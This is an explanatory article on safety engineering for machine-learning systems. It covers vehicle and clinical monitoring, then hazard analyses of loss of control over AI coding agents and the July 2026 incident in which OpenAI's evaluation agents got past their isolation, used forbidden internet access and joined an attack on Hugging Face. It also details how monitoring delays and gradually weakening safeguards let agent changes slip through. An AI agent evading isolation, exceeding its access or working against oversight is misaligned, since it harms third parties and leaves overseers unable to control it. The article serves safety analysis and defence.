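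Suppose a model's score for braking is 0.90 when an object is 40 metres away and 0.94 at 36 metres. A straight line between these points gives 0.92 at 38 metres. If the model gives 0.30 instead, the gap of 0.62 reveals an error that tests at 36 and 40 metres would miss. Dietterich warns that existing methods for finding the largest gap may not work for large models. The check also suits inputs such as speed and distance better than photos, because averaging two photos produces a double exposure that no camera on the road would record.

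### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, so it covers a robotaxi but not a brake that assists a driver. UL Standards & Engagement added self-driving trucks in the third edition, published in March 2023 (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*). The standard requires a safety case that covers the whole life of the product, and lists topics that the case should address. According to the scope statement on GlobalSpec, the standard's requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams should add topics relevant to their own product and domain.

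An assessor then checks whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that experts from the development team assess the technical details. The company does not have to publish the safety case, and the assessor's report states how far the safety case conforms to the standard without revealing its contents. Outsiders could find the inconsistent limit in SMIRK's results only because Borg and colleagues published everything.

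ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise although nothing has broken. In the emergency brake, a failed heater that lets the camera's glass mist over belongs under the older ISO 26262, while a threshold that makes the detector report people too late belongs under ISO 21448. Borg and colleagues worked from a draft of ISO 21448 and describe its process as a loop:

1. Engineers specify the function and analyse its risks.
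2. If a risk is unacceptable, they look for the conditions that trigger it and change the function.
3. They test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about.
4. They search for hazardous scenarios they don't know about, and add any they find to the known ones.
5. They release the system only if the remaining risk is small enough.

The process covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on the emergency brake, but excludes deliberate attacks. UL 4600 covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor.

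ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Before ISO published it, Borg and colleagues expected that manufacturers would need a solid safety argument to show compliance. Following these standards does not make a weak argument strong. SMIRK's team followed both AMLAS and the draft of ISO 21448, but its safety case still contains two different limits for the same requirement.

### What to watch after release

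Engineers often learn too late whether a model's predictions were right. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a way to detect problems sooner, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Each day, their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Without needing data on who had died, a monitor compared the model's predictions for recent patients with those for a reference group, and reported a shift when the two differed by more than chance would explain.

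The monitor detected a shift when the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to teaching hospitals, but not when they moved one the other way. It also detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. After one of those changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded another blood test. Engineers would have had trouble predicting which of these changes mattered.

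Whether the monitor detected a shift also depended on the length of the comparison window. It found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but 14-day windows revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A window that is too long can average away a short crisis, while a very short one contains too few patients.

Subasri and colleagues found that updating the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Training for too long on recent patients made the model forget older patterns. They report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with a frozen model during the pandemic. That is hard to believe, because the frozen model would have had to score 0.56 or less, at best little better than guessing. The study simulated the updates on past records, so the updated models never influenced anyone's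 treatment.

A monitor that tracks only predictions cannot detect every change. If a new treatment halves the number of deaths but patients arrive with the same symptoms and test results, the predictions stay the same even though they are now wrong. The hospital still has to check outcomes when they become available.

It should also check more than one measure. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied two German hospitals. At one of them, a sepsis model changed like this:

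| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.956 |
| Patients with sepsis, per 10,000 cases | 167 | 166 |
| Cases with an alert, per 10,000 | 1,186 | 1,717 |

Staff would have had 45 per cent more alerts for the same number of sepsis cases. The AUROC barely changed because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. Suppose four patients have predicted risks of 1, 2, 3 and 8 per cent and the alert threshold is 2.67 per cent, as it was at this hospital. Two patients trigger an alert. If every prediction rises by one percentage point, three do, but the ranking stays the same.

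The researchers think the extra alerts came from longer patient records. They found no measurable loss of clinical benefit, but their calculation does not account for staff starting to ignore alerts. The alert rate stayed level at the other hospital, so each hospital needs its own monitoring. When a model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are inaccurate, engineers can often recalibrate it without retraining.

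### Triggers for a fallback or a new analysis

A measurement helps only if someone has decided in advance what result will lead to action. For the emergency brake, the manufacturer might set these triggers:

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the camera's view | The detector could no longer find a standard dummy at 40 metres | The car warns the driver within 5 seconds |
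| Needless hard braking | More than once in 100,000 miles | The update team stops releasing the newest version |
| Pedestrians detected per mile, by lighting | A drop of a tenth within two weeks in one region | Engineers inspect a sample of images |
| Videos of drivers braking suddenly | Two videos show the same kind of missed pedestrian | Analysts repeat the hazard analysis for that scenario |
| Changes outside the car, such as a new traffic law | Any change that contradicts an assumption | The safety team reviews every argument that uses the assumption |

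The car has to respond to the first trigger by itself, because a person at the manufacturer would be too slow. The last trigger works only if the safety case records which arguments depend on which assumptions.

Too many triggers produce too many false alarms. If engineers test one measurement every day and act on any result that would occur by chance 1 per cent of the time, they will get three or four false alarms a year. With 20 measurements, they will get about 73. They can reduce this number by requiring a second result to confirm the first, unless waiting would be dangerous.

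### Near misses and continual redesign

Dietterich regards safety as both control and continual redesign. In this view, engineers never finish the design because new kinds of hazard keep appearing, and near misses are an early sign of them.

Some near misses are easy to detect. Engineers put a safety margin around each known hazard and record every time the system enters that margin, for example when a car brakes extremely hard or comes within 2 metres of a cyclist. Dietterich points out that this method does not detect cases in which someone else prevented the accident.

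Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres a second is 30 metres from the point where a pedestrian is about to cross its path. The pedestrian is 3 metres from that point and walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second, so both would reach it in two seconds. The pedestrian notices the car and jumps back, and the car passes 2.5 metres away. The car's log shows a safe distance, so to recognise the near miss, the software has to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking.

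Dietterich calls this a *counterfactual near miss* and says that AI still lacks methods to detect such events. The arithmetic is simple once someone knows that the pedestrian reacted to the car, but it is hard to distinguish that pedestrian from one who stopped to answer the phone. Anomaly detection methods are more mature, but none is guaranteed to find everything new.

A near miss leads to a better design only if the organisation can still change the design. Dietterich quotes the resilience researcher David Woods, who describes a resilient system as "poised to adapt". The original design process followed one path through many possible designs, and Dietterich wants organisations to keep that process "on standby" so that they can resume it and choose another path.

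For the emergency brake, this means keeping the original recordings, the hazard analysis, the test track and the reasons for rejecting other designs. If videos show that the detector reports people too late on unlit roads, the engineers can look up why they decided against a second sensor and check whether those reasons still hold. Keeping these things costs money in years when nothing goes wrong, and Dietterich lists budget cuts and staff reductions among the disturbances that push a system towards danger. The proposal is sensible, but Dietterich presents it as a research goal and offers no measurements of how much it reduces accidents.

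### Who may approve a change

Monitoring fails if nobody has the duty to act on it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that participants commonly had trouble with models that worked for one group of patients and failed for another. A company or hospital should therefore name the people who may approve each kind of change before the first release:

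| Change | What it affects | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a version or narrow the domain | Availability, and anyone who relies on the system | Any safety engineer on duty, alone |
| Recalibrate the model's probabilities | Thresholds and alert rates | The independent test team |
| Retrain the model | All test results for the old version | The independent test team and the head of safety |
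| Raise a threshold, widen the domain or remove a safeguard | The hazard analysis as well as the tests | A safety board that includes operators, and the regulator where the law requires it |

One person should be able to restrict the system quickly, because people could die before a meeting is held. Expanding what the system may do should be slower and need several people, including some who don't gain from an early release. In an emergency, though, even a restriction can do harm. A hospital that switches off a sepsis model needs enough nurses to watch for sepsis without it, and a robotaxi company that suspends its service has to get its cars off the road.

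The independent test team should collect its own data, as the National Academies committee recommends. Otherwise it may repeat the developers' omissions. For each change, the team should also mark every piece of evidence in the safety case that the change affects. If the update team retrains the pedestrian detector, the 299 staged approaches are evidence only about the old detector. The testers can repeat them, or use recordings to argue that the new detector reports pedestrians at least as early as the old one. If they can do neither, the company should keep the old version.

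Regulators have not settled how much a model may change after approval. Subasri and colleagues note that the rules for clinical AI do not clearly define which parts may change. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. That restriction is still a good default for safety-critical systems, because a model that learns continuously becomes a new version after every update, and no test team could approve each version before it takes effect.

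## Applying the methods to a company that uses AI coding agents

A *coding agent* is a program, built on a language model, that writes, runs and changes software with little step-by-step instruction. AI companies use such agents on their own code, which can include the code for testing and monitoring models. A coding agent can therefore sometimes change the tests that determine whether the company may release it, which the pedestrian detector can't do.

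In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply three hazard analysis methods to a generic company that develops the most capable AI models. They define *loss of control* as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, tests or releases in time to prevent serious harm. For example, under this definition, a company that needs a day to reverse a change has lost control of any change that does serious harm within an hour.

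The researchers worked from published safety frameworks and risk reports, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Californian and EU law. They assumed that the company already has these safeguards:

- Access controls protect the trained models and other sensitive resources.
- At least some agents work in *sandboxes*, which are restricted computing environments.
- An automated monitor, itself a language model, reads records of the agents' work and passes suspicious cases to people.
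- Human reviewers approve code before it joins the shared codebase.
- Employees can report worrying behaviour, and a team investigates incidents.

### STECA: checking a plan of control for gaps

STPA works best once engineers have a fairly detailed design. In *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) introduced Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) for the stage before such a design exists. They cite a defence-industry estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions affecting safety are made at this stage. Older methods offer little help so early. For example, one analysis of a new air-traffic system listed causes such as "human error" and "coding error", which are too general to guide a design.

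STECA starts with a *concept of operations*, a plain-language description of who will run a system and how. Analysts turn it into a table of control loops and treat any empty cell as a finding. They then check whether each loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether controllers coordinate.

AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents. Their table has 21 rows, including these four:

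| Control action | Who does it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve code before it joins the codebase | Human reviewer | The change, test results and an AI reviewer's comments |
| Decide what the model may access, and update this over time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Allow internal use of a model before a full audit | Executive safety officer | Not stated |
| Pause or restrict a model if confidence in it falls | Not stated | Not stated |

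The analysis produced about 50 findings. The public documents describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, so the findings on those topics mostly concern whether the safeguards are fast or large enough. For example, one company's human reviewers read about thirty summaries of agents' work a week. If the agents' work triples and the reviewers still read thirty, the share they review falls by two-thirds.

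The documents contain much less about who sets the rules. Four actions have no named owner: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, pausing a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk summaries and incident reports, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them.

The documents describe four mechanisms that enforce rules, such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes them. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so it may be nobody's job to notice if a hundred small exceptions add up to very broad access.

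Carlucci and colleagues also report that one role can expand a model's use but no role can reduce it. This overstates the gap, because in their own table the safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, no role in the table is responsible for deciding to pause a model already in use.

An owner may exist inside a company without appearing in its publications, so STECA mostly produces questions rather than conclusions. In a second pass, the researchers compare each requirement with other evidence, such as operational research and whistleblowers' accounts, and mark it "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown". Each "unknown" is something they think the company should disclose.

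### STPA: stopping an agent too late

For STPA, the researchers used a simple control structure in which a safety team and a software engineer control the agent, and the agent controls the codebase. One unsafe control action is the safety team stopping an agent only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen because the team sees the problem but takes too long to get a decision, or because an alert waits in a queue.

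According to the public documents, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent's work ends. Suppose an agent starts a two-hour task at 2 p.m.:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 | The agent writes a harmful change |
| 4:00 | The agent finishes, and the monitor starts reading the record |
| 4:10 | A reviewer approves the change, and other systems start using it |
| 4:30 | The monitor's alert reaches a person |
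| 4:50 | That person gets permission to stop the agent |

By 4:50 the change has been spreading for 40 minutes, and there is nothing left to stop. A more accurate monitor would not help, but the company could hold each change until its monitoring result arrives, which would delay this one by 20 minutes. It could also let the person on duty act without permission.

Holding changes does not help with commands that take effect immediately, such as deleting a file. For those, the company has to monitor the agent while it works or block risky commands in advance. The study's general requirement is that oversight be faster than the agent for every action that affects safety. If it isn't, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output.

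The researchers used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios and another copy of the model to group them into 35 types. They acknowledge that the list may therefore reflect the model's blind spots.

### FRAM: harm from ordinary variation

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, looks for harm in a system where every part works acceptably. Analysts list the activities that make up the work and describe each one by up to six aspects. For code review, these might be:

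| Aspect | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | A change that a developer submits |
| Output | New code in the shared codebase |
| Precondition | The automated tests have finished |
| Resource | The reviewer's time |
| Control | The review rules and the monitor's risk score |
| Time | A release deadline |

Two activities are coupled if the output of one is the input, control or another aspect of the other. Analysts ask how much each output normally varies in quality and timing, and what happens when several are barely acceptable at once. For example, a developer gives a vague instruction, the agent makes a sensible but wrong guess, the risk score arrives late and the reviewer is busy. Each of these is common, but together they can let a serious defect through. FRAM's term for this is *resonance*, by analogy with small pushes that add up to make a swing go high.

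Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns. In the first, safeguards weaken together. Company policies set the agents' permissions, the review rules and the monitor's alert thresholds. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to get work done faster, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce safety.

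Suppose four safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes, independently of one another. All four then miss 1 dangerous change in 10,000. If each miss rate doubles to 20 per cent, all four miss 16 in 10,000. The system as a whole then misses 16 times as many dangerous changes, although someone checking any single safeguard would find only that its miss rate had doubled.

More work can have this effect even if nobody changes a rule. If ten reviewers each have six hours a day, they can spend 18 minutes on each of 200 daily changes. If agents raise the number of changes to 600, they have 6 minutes for each.

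The second pattern occurs when the company replaces the model. Its agents' behaviour changes overnight, but the monitor's thresholds are still set for the old model. For example, the monitor might miss 10 per cent of the old model's dangerous actions but 40 per cent of the new model's. The company causes this distribution shift itself, so it can plan for it.

In the third pattern, agents' code becomes the standard for judging later code. Suppose a codebase starts with no agent-written code, developers replace a random 5 per cent of it every month, and agents write 80 per cent of the new code. The agents' share of the codebase reaches 37 per cent after one year and 57 per cent after two. If the agents tend to omit the check for whether a user's access has expired, their tests will probably omit it too. A reviewer who compares new code with existing code will then see nothing unusual. This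 loop resembles the one in which a hospital's model learned from records that its own predictions had influenced.

In the fourth pattern, a reviewer first reads the explanation that an agent attaches to its code, and may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe. More time would not necessarily help, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's explanation.

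### Why tests of the model would miss these problems

Companies usually test a model by giving it tasks and scoring what it does, which can show whether it is able to write malicious code or inclined to deceive its users. But suppose a model passes 99 per cent of its safety tests in January, and by June its users submit three times as many code changes, 40 agents have exceptions to the access rules, and the only person who knew how to pause the model has left. The model would still pass 99 per cent of the tests, because they don't measure how the company uses and controls it.

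This argument is sound, but it does not show that a company needs these three methods. An ordinary management audit might also reveal that nobody is responsible for deciding when to pause a model, and Carlucci and colleagues did not compare their results with one. A company using these methods must still test the model to know how fast and how capable its safeguards must be.

### What the study leaves open

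FRAM is designed to analyse work as people actually do it, which often differs from how companies describe it. The researchers used only public sources, so they analysed the companies' descriptions. They did not confirm that any of the four patterns occurs in a real company. They also acknowledge that their results, like those of other hazard analyses, depend on the analyst.

They give no likelihoods and do not rank the hazards. There is no accepted way to break loss of control down into steps with measurable probabilities, and there are no catastrophic cases to count. A company with records of its incidents, alerts and reviews could at least rank the hazards that arise often.

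FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that nobody is working against the safeguards. An agent working against them could look for the weakest point instead of meeting it by chance, and the estimate of 16 in 10,000 would be far too low. FRAM normally treats technology as predictable, too, but the researchers had to drop that assumption because coding agents vary as much as people do.

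They discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem. This is a good sign, because the method would be of little use if it ruled nothing out.

### A broader definition of loss of control

Regulators and researchers define loss of control in several ways. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on Leveson's accident model. It defines loss of control as any case where a system that has controls operates outside its safety constraints.

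Suppose an agent's change breaks a security rule and an engineer reverses it ten minutes later, before any harm occurs. The company lost control for those ten minutes by Barrett and colleagues' definition, but not by Carlucci and colleagues', because it could still reverse the change in time. The broader definition is useful for finding weaknesses early, but a company that used it to count incidents would group trivial lapses with disasters.

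Barrett and colleagues sort the causes by where they arise in the control loop:

| Part of the loop | Examples of causes |
|---|---|
| The controller's rules | Managers relax a safeguard after a quiet period, or won't switch off a system that the business depends on |
| The controller's process model | Staff underestimate what the AI can do, or don't notice that its surroundings have changed |
| The controlled process | The AI follows only the instructions that fit its own goals |
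| Commands and feedback | An update takes too long to install, or the AI's reports are misleading |

They also describe how controls decay gradually as people become complacent or their understanding of the system goes out of date, so several weaknesses can exist for years until one event exposes them together. They recommend regular audits and a formal check of every change, which would also help against the drift that FRAM predicts.

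Their evidence is one invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. In one scenario, the agent finds patterns that predict threats better than the staff's list of suspicious words. The staff notice that it has ignored messages containing those words and order it to use the list again. As a result, they miss more threats. This is a good example of how an outdated process model can lead to a harmful command. But the researchers applied the framework themselves and did not compare it with another method or test it on a real system.

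The framework covers people who control a single system in operation. It leaves out managers and regulators, groups of agents, and AI that helps the controllers, all of which matter at a company with coding agents. Unlike FRAM, it does include AI that misleads its overseers. Both studies warn about delay and gradual decay, but Fillingham worked on both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

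### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with many agents it meant to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 of those later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, said it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

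Three accounts show how slowly the warnings led to action: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents with forbidden internet access |
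| 27 June | An alert reaches on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, but those in charge don't realise how significant the agents' communication is |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The late-May observation is an example of feedback that did not reach the right controller, and the decision of 27 June is an example of a missing command to stop. OpenAI also did not monitor the written reasoning of the agents in these evaluations, although it already did so for most of its internal coding agents.

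OpenAI has since clarified its rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, so a 30-minute limit would have been short enough. This judgement is made in hindsight, and it holds only if responders would have treated the alert as severe.

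The incident supports the June study's concerns about unclear responsibilities and late interventions, although those concerns are broad enough to fit many incidents. It does not test the study's predictions about replaced models or agent-written code. It falls partly outside FRAM's scope, because some agents continued after recognising that their actions were unauthorised. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some similar behaviour, so both the model and the organisation needed to change.

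### What a company would have to measure

Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies track how much of their agents' work they monitor, how long it takes to act on an alert, how many changes each reviewer handles, how good a sample of the reviews is, and how many exceptions to the rules exist and how old they are. To test the predictions, a company should also decide in advance which results would count against them:

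| Prediction | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions come too late | Time from a harmful action to the stop, in staged exercises | Nearly every stop comes before the harm spreads |
| Safeguards weaken together | Share of planted defects that each safeguard misses, every three months | Miss rates stay level while the number of changes grows |
| Monitoring lags behind a new model | Share of staged problems that the monitor catches before and after the switch | The share does not fall |
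| Agents' code becomes the standard | Defects that agents' tests miss but independently written tests catch | The number does not grow with the agents' share of the code |
| Explanations sway reviewers | Defects found by reviewers who read the explanation before or after the code | Both groups find equally many |

The planted defects should be harmless, and the company should remove them before release. It should use new ones of similar difficulty each time, so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them. The last test needs about 80 reviews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in the share of defects found.

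Average response times can also mislead. If staff act on 95 alerts after 10 minutes and on 5 after 10 hours, the average is about 40 minutes, which describes none of the alerts. A company should report the slowest responses and what the agents did before staff acted.

Publishing every detail could help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues recommend two levels of disclosure. The public would get totals and redacted figures, and an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would get the full data in confidence. Companies could start by publishing the names of the roles that may pause a model or grant an exception, since these would reveal little to an attacker.

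Current laws mostly require companies to publish their safety frameworks, and generally don't require them to publish operational figures such as review time per change. That time can fall from 18 minutes to 6 while the published framework remains accurate.
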